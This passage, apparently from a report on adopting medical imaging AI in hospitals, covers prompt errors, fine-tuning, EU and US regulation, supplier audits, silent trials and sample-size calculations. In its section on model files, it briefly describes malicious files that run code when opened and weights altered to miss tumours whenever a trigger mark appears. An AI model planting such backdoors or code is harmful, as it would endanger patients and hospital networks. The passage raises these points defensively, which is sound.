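Shrinking the prompts reduced accuracy more than enlarging them. The liver's Dice score barely changed until the error reached about five voxels, but the spleen, kidneys and gallbladder lost accuracy with smaller errors. nnInteractive was clearly more accurate than SAM-Med3D when the prompt was exact, but its accuracy fell faster as prompts got worse. SAM-Med3D's stability may be partly an artefact of the test, because the team had cropped each scan around the organ, which a clinician is unlikely to do.

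The results for small organs are more relevant to head and neck cancer, since an affected lymph node can be smaller than a gallbladder. But the errors were synthetic, and abdominal organs are a poor substitute for tumours. A hospital would learn more by having several of its own clinicians prompt the model on the same patients and comparing the contours.

A prompt can also help a model segment unfamiliar anatomy. In work reported in the ESR abstracts, a Cologne team tested TotalSegmentator and nnInteractive on MRI scans from two groups of patients. The team prompted nnInteractive with one box around each organ.

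| | TotalSegmentator, mean Dice (range) | nnInteractive, mean Dice (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Polycystic kidneys (102 scans) | 0.32 (0.03–0.90) | 0.78 (0.09–0.97) |
| Prostate (40 scans) | 0.85 (0.74–0.91) | 0.80 (0.31–0.92) |

Cysts make polycystic kidneys look very different from normal ones, so TotalSegmentator often missed most of the organ. The box gave nnInteractive the kidney's location, which is a large part of the task, so the comparison does not show that nnInteractive is better at recognising kidneys. On the prostate, TotalSegmentator had the higher average and a much better worst case. nnInteractive's worst scores, 0.09 and 0.31, are so low that someone has to check every contour.

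nnInteractive outlines only what the user marks, so it can't alert a radiologist to an overlooked node. If the hospital wanted tumour volumes measured without user input, a promptable model such as nnInteractive would be the wrong choice.

### Fine-tuning makes a new model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a published model on local scans. Training may change every weight or only a small set of added weights, which takes less computing power. Either way, the model produces different contours, and its developers measured the published accuracy with the original weights.

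More training data usually helps, but an individual update can make a model worse. Another German team in the ESR abstracts trained a model in three rounds to outline the layers of the uterus on MRI, using 32, then 98, then 122 examples. It measured Dice for three layers at two points in the menstrual cycle. All six scores rose in the second round. In the third, five fell by 0.02 to 0.04 and one stayed the same. The fall may be due to chance, since the test group had only 16 women, but the team could detect it only because it tested each version.

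Published research offers little guidance on how to fine-tune a model. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and found that updating all the weights, some of them or none was not consistently best. Only 24.5 percent of the studies had a confirmed independent external test, and 1.4 percent reported on calibration or uncertainty. When a paper reports that a fine-tuned model beat the original, the result is therefore usually evidence only about the hospital where the researchers did the work.

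The new tests need patients whom the team did not use for fine-tuning, and local cases are scarce. If the hospital has contours for 60 patients, trains on 40 and finds no failures in the other 20, the model's true failure rate could still be about 14 percent. The team also has to repeat any earlier tests that matter, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at some tasks. Fine-tuning on 40 patients treated with radiotherapy might improve the contours for that group and worsen them for people who are going to have surgery.

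Hospitals can get around the shortage by training together. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own scans and sends only the updated weights to a central computer, which averages them. In a test on 3,420 brain MRI scans from five institutions, also among the ESR abstracts, models trained at single institutions had a mean Dice of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the federated model and 0.79 for a model trained on all the scans in one place. The federated model's score ranged from 0.70 to 0.81 between institutions, so each institution would need its own test.

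### Who becomes the manufacturer

Modifying a model can also change who is legally responsible for it. Under the MDR, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. US rules are less clear about who is responsible.

| What the hospital does | Manufacturer in the EU | Manufacturer in the US |
|---|---|---|
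| Uses a regulated model as the instructions describe | Supplier | Supplier |
| Fine-tunes or recalibrates it in a way the supplier has not provided for | Probably the hospital | Probably the hospital |
| Uses a downloaded research model for patient care | Hospital | Probably the hospital, if the model is a device |
| Feeds one product's output into another, against the first one's label | Probably the hospital, for the combination | Unclear |

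Under the table's second row, a hospital that recalibrates a survival model may become the manufacturer of the corrected model if the supplier's instructions do not allow for recalibration, even though the work may take a statistician only an afternoon. The hospital would avoid this by leaving the wrong percentages in place. The best solution is for the supplier to include recalibration in the intended use and specify how to do it.

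The last row applies to the hospital's own plan if the contouring product's label rules out measuring tumour volume. If the hospital still passes the volume to a survival model, it creates a system for which neither supplier has provided evidence.

Liability may also depend on how much a hospital changes a model. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes a US discussion draft from March 2026 under which an organisation that "substantially modifies" an AI system may count as its developer. If the original developer and the hospital both contributed to a patient's harm, the patient could claim full damages from either. The draft is not law, but the guide says such proposals raise basic questions for centres that fine-tune models.

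### The EU's exemption for in-house devices

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make and use its own device without a CE mark or a notified body. The hospital still has to meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and it must satisfy these conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
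- It justifies in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets the specific needs of its patients at an appropriate level of performance.
- It gives the national authority information about the device on request.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and states that it meets the general requirements, or explains which ones it does not fully meet.
- It documents the design, the manufacturing process, the performance data and the intended purpose, and ensures that it makes the device accordingly.
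- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

The exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale, and member states can restrict particular types of in-house device.

The condition on equivalent devices is the hardest for the PET/CT model to meet, because several companies sell contouring software. The hospital could argue that CT-only products do not meet its patients' needs, but it would need evidence, such as the number of lymph nodes that a commercial product missed on the hospital's scans. A lower price would not be enough under the article's wording, which concerns patients' needs. If a company starts selling an equivalent PET/CT product, the justification may no longer hold and the hospital may have to switch.

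The ban on transfers limits cooperation. If five separate hospitals train a federated model, each may use a device partly made by other legal entities, and the exemption was not written for that case. The Commission's reform proposal of December 2025 would allow transfers between health institutions when patient safety or public health justifies them. That could help a small hospital without data scientists. But the model would also be used on patients unlike those of the hospital that built it, so the receiving hospital should have to test it first.

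An in-house model would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act either, because that status depends on assessment by a notified body. For many in-house models, then, only the hospital that built the software examines the evidence before doctors use it. The public declaration at least lets outsiders learn that the model exists.

### Hospital-built models in American law

The US has no equivalent of Article 5(5), but American hospitals still build their own models. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products* (2021) mentions one hospital system's model for predicting which discharged patients will be readmitted.

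FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice from registering as manufacturers. In the agency's example, a doctor who creates an app for recording heart signals may share it with partners in a group practice, but becomes a manufacturer by promoting it to other physicians. The exemption matters because registration triggers many of the other duties.

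It is unclear whether a hospital counts as a practitioner. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, a 2023 analysis by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, argues that a doctor who writes an algorithm for his or her own patients should qualify, but that a hospital employing data scientists to build one does not. Some states do not allow corporations to practise medicine, and state medical boards, which license doctors, are not set up to review software. The lawyers also cite a 2011 rule on software that transfers and displays device data. Under that rule, a hospital that modified such software beyond the maker's specifications became a manufacturer, and the lawyers think the principle applies more widely. The firm had petitioned the FDA over its 2022 decision-support guidance, which it said went beyond the law, so it does not generally favour a broad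 reading of the agency's powers.

The firm's analysis cited, as one precedent, the FDA's plan to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use. The FDA issued that rule in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, holding that such tests are professional services, not devices. Hospitals could make the same argument about models their own staff build and run. The argument is weaker for software, because the 21st Century Cures Act removed only some software from the definition of a device, which implies that Congress regarded other software as covered.

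If a hospital's model falls under the decision-support exemption, as a survival model that uses typed-in data might, the hospital does not need to settle the question.

### Risk calculators that the FDA never reviewed

Doctors used risk calculators long before they were called AI. The ABCD² score, for example, adds points for age, blood pressure, symptoms and diabetes to estimate the risk of a stroke after a temporary blockage of blood to the brain. For years the FDA did not review most such tools. According to MedTech Dive, the agency's 2022 guidance extended its oversight to software that predicts the risk of sepsis or stroke.

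Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued that the agency's approach to AI tools inside medical record systems could conflict with the original intent of the law (Craven, 2025, *Gottlieb*).

Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can now fall outside the device rules, according to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm AGG. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours still needs review. FDA Law Blog points out that the guidance sets no cut-off between these cases. The hospital's model estimates survival over two years, which is far longer than 24 hours, so it can probably fall outside the device rules too.

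Under British guidance, whether a clinical calculator counts as a medical device depends on how easily a user can check the calculation. According to *Appendix 2*, the guidance's annex on these calculators, a simple sum of points such as ABCD² is unlikely to be a device, while a more complex score may be one. This is a sensible way to catch programming errors, but checking the sum does not show whether a score of five corresponds to the stated risk of stroke.

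Long use is some evidence in a calculator's favour, because researchers have had years to test the best-known ones on patients outside the original data. A hospital's new neural network has no such history of testing, even if the FDA treats both the same way.

### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

In a 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Gottlieb, now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed a separate set of rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argued that Congress should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts told the trade publication of RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that they supported the plan (*Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

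Some university hospitals also want more room to experiment, and have made a different proposal in response to the same problem. In its February 2026 letter *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, UC Health, which comprises the University of California's six academic health centres, asked the federal health department for sandboxes. These are generally supervised trials under relaxed rules.

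The strongest arguments for separate rules for in-house models are technical. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients avoids much of the loss of accuracy that usually occurs when a model is used at a new site. It can also obtain those patients' outcomes and correct the model without waiting for a supplier. Requiring a full device submission for each of dozens of small models would probably stop most of them, including some that would have helped patients.

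Health Law Advisor made the opposing case three years earlier. It argued that good intentions do not exempt hospitals from oversight and that the FDA's role includes providing an outside check on algorithms that affect patients. It also warned that activities which start small tend to grow, as happened when laboratories first developed their own tests for unusual local needs and later competed with commercial manufacturers.

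The more serious objection is the lack of an outside check. When a hospital builds, tests and approves a model, the people who judge the results may be colleagues of those who made it, and even a prestigious university can leak test patients into its training data. There is also no obvious reason to limit the rules to academic centres. A community hospital that recalibrates a survival model needs them just as much, though it may have fewer people able to do the work.

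Separate rules would be worth having if they included the best parts of the EU's exemption, especially the public declaration and the duty to review clinical experience, and added a test by people outside the development team. Without that test, the rules would mainly give hospitals legal certainty and offer patients little.

### Software and model files from strangers

Even a model that a hospital trains itself contains much software written by others. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, calls such components SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". The term covers software that was not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. nnU-Net and PyTorch, the machine-learning library it runs on, would both normally qualify.

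The standard allows these components but makes the manufacturer responsible for them. For software that could cause injury, the manufacturer has to:

1. record each component's name, maker and exact version;
2. state what the component must do and what it needs to run;
3. check the published list of known faults for any that could harm a patient;
4. consider what happens if the component fails, and add safeguards;
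5. decide how to evaluate and install updates.

An EU hospital that relies on the in-house exemption must still meet the general safety requirements, which include state-of-the-art software development. Following IEC 62304 is the usual way to show this, but it is not mandatory.

The standard dates from 2006 and suits ordinary code better than trained weights. PyTorch has a public list of faults, and engineers can read its code. Nobody can find a model's faults by reading its millions of weights, so the hospital has to test for them. Safeguards are also easier to add for a contour, which a radiation oncologist can redraw, than for a survival estimate.

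Model files also carry a security risk. Many PyTorch models come in a format that can contain code along with the weights, and that code may run as soon as someone opens the file. A malicious file could copy patient records or give an attacker access to the hospital's network. Recent versions of PyTorch block such code by default, but some tools turn this protection off to load older models.

Hospitals can reduce the risk by downloading from the developer's official page, comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the published one, and preferring formats that hold only numbers. They should also open new files first on an isolated computer without patient data. These steps do not protect against weights that someone has deliberately altered, for example to make a network miss tumours whenever a certain mark appears in the image. Such a model could pass every accuracy test on ordinary scans,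 so it matters who made the file and who could have changed it since.

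## Auditing a supplier's model before clinical use

After a hospital identifies a promising model from documents and published results, the next step before clinical use is an audit, in which the hospital runs the model on local cases and looks for ways it fails. How much the auditors can find depends on what the supplier lets them see.

### What each level of access reveals

| The hospital has | What it can check | Faults that can stay hidden |
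|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Accuracy on local scans; the effect of altered scans | The cause of an error; failures too rare for the sample; flaws in the supplier's own tests |
| Documents as well | Whether the purpose, version and scanner requirements fit; gaps in earlier tests | Anything the supplier left out or got wrong |
| A training-data summary as well | Missing patient groups; the contouring guideline; whether local scans were in the training data | Wrong labels, duplicate patients and shortcuts in the data |
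| Weights and code as well | How the software prepares scans; what information the network extracts | Rare failures; deliberately hidden triggers |

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, call an audit "black box" if it uses only the model's outputs and "white box" if it uses the code and weights. They think hospitals can learn most of what they need without the code, as long as the supplier lets them run new cases. They also give the training scans low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly in use. A good description of those data is more useful, since it can show which patient groups are rare in them.

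Limited access is reasonable for finding out how often a contour fails, but explaining a failure may take more. With the weights, auditors can test whether a network has learned to recognise hospitals. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes the method, which is to keep the network fixed and train a small second model to predict the hospital or scanner from the network's internal features. If the second model succeeds, the features contain information about where a scan came from. The network may not use that information in its predictions, so the auditors still need to compare its accuracy within each hospital.

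### Why suppliers withhold material

A supplier's weights and code are trade secrets, and a competitor who obtained them could copy the product. The training data have commercial value too, but they are also patient records, and a head and neck CT without a name may still show enough of the face to identify the patient. Contracts with the hospitals that supplied the scans may let the company train on them but not share them.

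Suppliers should still share a table of training patients by scanner, stage and HPV status. The table identifies nobody if it leaves out very small groups, and it would help a competitor little. American hospitals will have a weaker claim to such information once HTI-5 takes effect, so they need to ask for it before they sign a contract. The contract should also let the hospital test the model on local scans and receive the probability maps as well as the finished contours.

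Withholding the weights protects a simple survival model less than a supplier may expect. The Cox equation can be rearranged as

$$\ln(-\ln S) = \ln(-\ln S_0) + \beta x$$

A model that predicts two-year survival from four numerical inputs has five unknowns: the baseline survival at two years and a weight for each input. A hospital could work out all five, to within rounding error, by entering five well-chosen imaginary patients, although the contract may forbid it. This does not work for a neural network with millions of weights.

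### Purpose and pass marks

Auditors start by writing down the purpose of each model. Liu and colleagues also ask them to state the intended impact, such as shorter planning times, because two hospitals may want different things from the same model.

The auditors then list what could go wrong and rank the risks. Commonly, they score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of noticing, then multiply the scores. On a scale of 1 to 4, missing a primary tumour entirely might score 4 for severity but 1 for frequency and 1 for difficulty of noticing, which gives 4. A tumour volume that is 40 percent too small might score 3, 3 and 4, which gives 36. The volume error gets priority because staff are unlikely to notice it before it reaches the survival model. Liu and colleagues warn that the multiplied scores only rank risks and do not measure safety.

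Next come the pass marks. These are illustrative:

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Primary tumour missed completely, or contour on the wrong side | None in 300 patients |
| Affected lymph nodes over 1 cm across | At least 85% found |
| Tumour volume | Error above 25% in at most one patient in ten |
| Time to a finished contour | Median at least five minutes shorter than by hand |
| Two-year survival | Average prediction within 5 percentage points of the observed rate |

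LesionTracer, the whole-body PET/CT model described earlier, would miss the volume threshold by a wide margin. Other hospitals could justify different thresholds. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large teaching hospital in Leeds appraises radiology AI, and reports that there is still no consensus on such thresholds. But a hospital should set its own before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a year negotiating a purchase will be tempted to accept 81 percent of nodes as close enough.

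### Local cases and a blinded reference

The hospital includes every eligible patient from a fixed period in the audit, because staff who choose cases by hand tend to pick clear ones. The auditors count scans on which the software crashes and exclude patients whose scans the supplier used for training. If an important group is rare, such as patients with a lot of dental metal, the auditors can add extra cases but should report them separately, because they would distort the overall failure rate.

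Two radiation oncologists then contour each scan under the hospital's own guideline, without seeing the model's output or each other's work, and a third settles large differences. The model's output is hidden because people who start from a model's contour tend to leave doubtful borders unchanged, which makes the model look more accurate. For lymph nodes, pathology is a better reference, but it exists only for patients who had surgery.

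Two readers would need a combined 200 hours to contour 300 patients at 20 minutes per contour. The hospital could instead have both readers contour 100 patients in full. For the other 200, one reader could spend five minutes per patient marking the tumour and affected nodes before looking at the model's result. This would take about 83 hours in total and still let the hospital check all 300 patients for serious failures.

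A small department can run a simpler audit. In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) suggest, as a minimum, a representative set of local cases, a defined use, a comparison with radiologists or another accepted reference, and separate results for the main scanners and protocols.

### Subgroups and altered images

Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Since a drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, the model did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

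Auditors of the PET/CT model would compare its results by scanner, tumour size, HPV status, sex and dental metal. They should treat any difference as a reason to investigate further, because comparing 12 independent subgroups at the usual 5 percent significance level gives a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The model can also appear safe in a small subgroup by chance.

A stress test deliberately alters images to find conditions that make the model fail. The auditor needs only the model's outputs, as long as the supplier's software accepts the altered files. Soliman's *A Framework for Post-Deployment Validation of CT Lung Nodule Detection AI* applied a stress test to a freely available model, using 21 scans with 126 lung nodules that at least three radiologists had marked.

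| Condition | Nodules found |
|---|---|
| Original scans | 45.2% |
| Noise as at half the radiation dose | 42.1% |
| Noise as at a quarter of the dose | 41.3% |
| Slices 3 mm thick | 41.3% |
| Slices 5 mm thick | 26.2% |

Noise made little difference, but 5-millimetre slices cut the share of nodules found by more than two fifths, so a hospital using this model would need to keep its slices thin. However, the model's low score on the original scans needs an explanation first. The model was trained on LUNA16, which was selected from the same public collection as the test scans, so it should have scored well on them. An error in preparing the scans could explain the low score, and might also affect how the model responds to thicker slices.

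For the PET/CT model, useful alterations include thicker slices, streaks from dental metal, and a PET image shifted five millimetres against the CT, as if the patient had moved. The auditors can stress-test the survival model without images by entering the 61-year-old man's data, changing one item at a time and checking that his estimated survival changes plausibly. If it rises when his cancer stage gets worse, they need an explanation. They should also leave his smoking history blank, because some software replaces a missing value with an average without warning.

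### Reviewing every serious failure

The failure-review step in this procedure comes from *The medical algorithmic audit*. Reviewers compare each serious error with cases the model handled correctly and look for what the errors have in common. Liu and colleagues call a recurring pattern a failure mode. If the reviewers suspect one, they label every case in the test set that has the suspected feature and measure the error rate in that group.

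Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, appeared repeatedly among the errors. The auditors then labelled all the hips with abnormal bones or joints and found an error rate of 50 percent in that group, compared with 2.5 percent overall. If such patients made up 2 percent of the total, they would add only one percentage point to the overall error rate, so an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem. The model also missed some fractures that were obvious to a human reader. According to The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), the audit also found lower sensitivity at the threshold chosen in advance.

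Once the hospital knows about a model's failure mode, it can require extra checks for the affected patients, exclude them from its use or reject the model. Exclusion works only if staff can recognise those patients before the model runs. It can also leave one group with slower or worse care than everyone else. Retraining the model or changing its built-in threshold is usually up to the supplier, which is a good reason to send the supplier the findings.

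### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but the hospital hides its output from the clinicians treating them. The trial can reveal problems that tests on stored scans do not. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists inputs that fail to arrive, long delays and an impractical number of alerts. In the running example, the hospital might discover that staff record the clinical stage only after Thursday's meeting, so the survival model would have to produce its estimate without the stage.

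Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, compared them with the actual stays and grouped the results by month. With about 175 admissions a month, if the model were right 80 percent of the time, the margin of error for one month would be about six percentage points, so a smaller drop in accuracy would not be good evidence that the model had got worse.

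Six months was long enough because most patients go home within weeks. Checking a two-year survival estimate takes far longer, so a short silent trial can show whether the inputs arrive and the software runs, but not whether the predicted survival percentages are right. It also adds little evidence on rare contour failures, because a clinic with 150 patients a year would see only about 37 in three months.

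Hiding the output raises the ethical question of what to do if the model marks a cancerous node that the doctors have missed. One solution is for a clinician outside the treatment team to review serious disagreements soon after the team has made its decision and to alert the team if the patient could be at risk. The hospital should decide how to handle such cases before the trial starts.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Their methods and terminology varied widely, and the review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. An international group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidelines. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

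Some hospitals already run models with their outputs hidden as part of their approval process. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a model in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) that was first run this way. Staff used the results to help choose the model's settings and prepare the safety case that the NHS requires of organisations introducing health software.

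### The decision and its record

The hospital compares each model's results with the pass marks and accepts the model, accepts it with limits, or rejects it. The decision may differ between the segmentation model and the survival model. If the contours pass but too many volumes are wrong, the hospital could use the contours for radiotherapy planning and give the survival model only volumes from contours that an oncologist has corrected.

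The audit record should state the exact model version, the patients and dates, the results, every serious failure, who made the decision and why. It should also state which changes, such as a new scanner, would require another audit. In Leeds, the AI board scores each product on a matrix that covers areas such as safety, cost, ethics and law. Cairns and colleagues value the scores partly because future staff can see why the hospital made a decision.

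*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* reports that, for 90 percent of the decision-makers in its study, information on performance, calibration and subgroups affected whether they would turn on a model. It also warns that internal audits may lack independence. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the people who argued for the purchase out of the failure review.

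### How many patients are enough

Suppose the contouring model has no serious failures in $n$ patients. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean result 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 100 patients, $p$ is about 3 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the hospital needs about 300 patients without a failure, and more if it finds any:

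| Serious failures found | Patients needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The strict version of this test rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, which is within the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. A hospital could reasonably accept 100 cases without a failure for a contour that an oncologist always checks, and require 300 or more if the volume goes to the survival model without review.

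Validating the survival model requires enough recorded outcomes as well as enough patients. A common older rule is to have at least 100 events. If 20 percent of patients die within two years, observing 100 deaths requires 500 patients. A clinic that sees 150 a year needs three years and four months to enrol them and another two years to follow the last one, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

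Newer methods, which the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues have published since 2021, replace the fixed minimum with a calculation. The hospital decides how precisely it needs to know each measure, such as overall calibration, the calibration slope, the C-index and net benefit. It works out the number of patients for each and uses the largest. For the overall death rate, a simple version that ignores censoring is

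$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

where $r$ is the expected death rate and $d$ is the margin of error. With $r$ at 20 percent, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 246 patients, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,540. The old rule's 500 patients give a margin of 3.5 points.

Estimating the calibration slope usually requires more patients. For a model with a C-index of about 0.7, 500 patients would give a confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 around a perfect slope of 1. That would rule out severe overfitting but not moderate overfitting. So the newer methods do not always require fewer patients, but they show what a given number of patients can establish.

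The quickest way for the clinic to avoid the five-year wait for outcomes is to run the model on past patients' scans that are at least two years old and compare its estimates with their actual survival. The clinic needs to use the information recorded at the time of the scan, without later corrections to the disease stage. If treatment has improved since then, a model that matches past survival will underestimate survival for current patients.

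Hospitals can also pool their tests. Five clinics of the same size would enrol 500 patients in eight months and have two-year outcomes after two years and eight months. But each would contribute only about 100 patients and 20 deaths. If the model overestimated survival at two clinics and underestimated it at the others, the errors could cancel out in the pooled result. The clinics should publish each site's results and estimate how much they vary. Most hospitals should probably test on past patients first, then use a pooled test to check the result on newer ones.

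### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Reference contours take a long time to draw, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. If a network gives its chosen labels an average probability of 90 percent, and its probabilities are reliable, about 90 percent of the labels should be right.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so their probabilities need correcting first. A standard method divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the estimated accuracy match the real accuracy on a labelled set of scans. This can go wrong in segmentation because nearly all voxels are background, and a network that finds no tumour may still label 99 percent of voxels correctly. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore correct the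 probabilities for each class separately in MOVAL, a tool they describe in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. MOVAL also combines several measures of confidence.

A simplified example shows how to estimate Dice from probabilities. Suppose a mask has 1,000 voxels with an average corrected probability of 0.85, so about 850 should be tumour. The small probabilities outside the mask add up to another 100 voxels of tumour that the model has probably missed. That makes about 950 tumour voxels in total, so the estimated Dice is 2 × 850 / (1,000 + 950), or 0.87.

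Suppose the model has also missed a lymph node of 200 voxels, giving each voxel a tumour probability of 0.01. The node adds only two voxels to the estimate. If the other probabilities are right, the real Dice is 0.79. The method fails here because the model is confident and wrong, which is the kind of error auditors most need to find.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks in 6,572 test settings. For segmentation, its estimation error was less than half that of earlier methods. But MOVAL needs the network's raw outputs, which many suppliers do not provide, and labelled scans from the original source. It is also designed mainly for differences in how hospitals acquire images, and a different mix of patients may change the relation between confidence and accuracy.

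Other methods compare a contour with a template of the expected shape, which works better for kidneys than for tumours because tumours have no standard shape. Survival models have no comparable shortcut. The average predicted risk gives the number of deaths to expect if the model is right, so it can't be used to detect that the model is wrong.

A hospital could use label-free estimates to decide which contours its experts should examine first. The estimates are too weak to replace the experts' reference when deciding whether to use the model.

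### How many hospitals test their models

In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked the models' accuracy and 44 percent had checked for bias, according to a summary from the University of Minnesota. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked about tests with data from the respondent's own hospital or health system. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, according to MedTech Dive.

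Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, compare that survey with the next one:

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |

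Their 2023 accuracy figure is slightly higher than 61 percent, probably because the two analyses handled the answers differently. The improvement came mostly from hospitals that tested more of their models, since the share of hospitals testing any models barely changed. In 2024, another 15 percent did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy.

These figures probably overstate how many hospitals do anything like a full audit. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, usually through the chief information officer, and a respondent could count a brief check as an evaluation. The surveys also covered models built into or launched from the health record, so they are a poor guide to imaging software. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55 percent of US hospitals used AI to help interpret images in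 2025. Of those hospitals, 73 percent got it only from sources other than their health-record company.

### Guidance and accreditation

In 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include clinicians and companies. It advises hospitals to set up an AI committee, ask suppliers for validation and bias data, test models on local patients before use and monitor the models afterwards. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen note in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance was not an accreditation requirement as of about the end of 2025. But a court might use it to judge whether a hospital had taken reasonable care.

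Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of these small hospitals could carry out an independent bias audit. A hospital that uses a model without the recommended tests because it can't afford them may face a greater legal risk, although courts may take its limited resources into account.

The American College of Radiology runs a more specialised programme, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI). According to Awais and Rehman, it provides a quality-assurance framework for acquiring, deploying, using, maintaining and monitoring imaging AI. The college also offers AI-LAB, which hospitals can use to evaluate models on their own data. Recognition under ARCH-AI is evidence that a department has a process for managing AI, but it does not certify that a particular model is accurate there.

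Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025) that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they can realistically evaluate it, and that most cannot run rigorous assessments themselves. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report she co-wrote with Angus, Khera and colleagues, describes considerable debate over which tools need evaluation, how to evaluate them and who is responsible.

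### The dispute over shared testing laboratories

CHAI has proposed a network of private "assurance laboratories" that would test models on behalf of many hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues see the appeal, because thousands of hospitals now have to repeat much of the same work. State agencies license doctors, so each hospital does not have to examine a doctor's basic competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI.

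The Biden administration was sympathetic to the testing laboratories, but the Trump administration opposes them. Critics fear that a private coalition with many industry members could favour the largest companies and in effect become a regulator. The concern is reasonable because a laboratory has a motive to please suppliers if they pay for its tests and help write the standards, and small companies may be unable to afford the fees. Public funding, open standards and a duty to publish failures would reduce these risks but not remove them.

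Shared laboratories would be most useful for work that a single hospital does badly. A laboratory with 5,000 scans could measure rare failures, test dozens of subgroups and run the same stress tests on competing products. Suppliers might also let it examine model weights that they would not show to every customer. But it could not tell a hospital how a model performs with that hospital's scanner, patients and contouring guideline. The accuracy of the first Epic sepsis model varied so much within a single hospital network that even a careful central test would have poorly predicted its accuracy at some of the hospitals. A small hospital that had a laboratory's results could limit its own audit to perhaps 100 consecutive cases and a short silent trial, which is much more realistic than doing the full audit alone.

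## Clinical use, monitoring and updates

Once a model is in use, clinicians who check its output are the main protection against its errors. Manufacturers sell contouring tools on the understanding that a qualified person will review every contour. This safeguard works only if the reviewer notices errors in output that is usually right.

### Time saved by editing contours

Correcting a model's contours is usually much faster than drawing them from scratch. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, contouring ten healthy organs in the head and neck took an average of 21.2 minutes by hand and 9.25 minutes by correcting a model's contours. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer*, a study at several centres, the average time to contour the clinical target volume also fell with AI assistance, from 12.4 to 7.1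 minutes.

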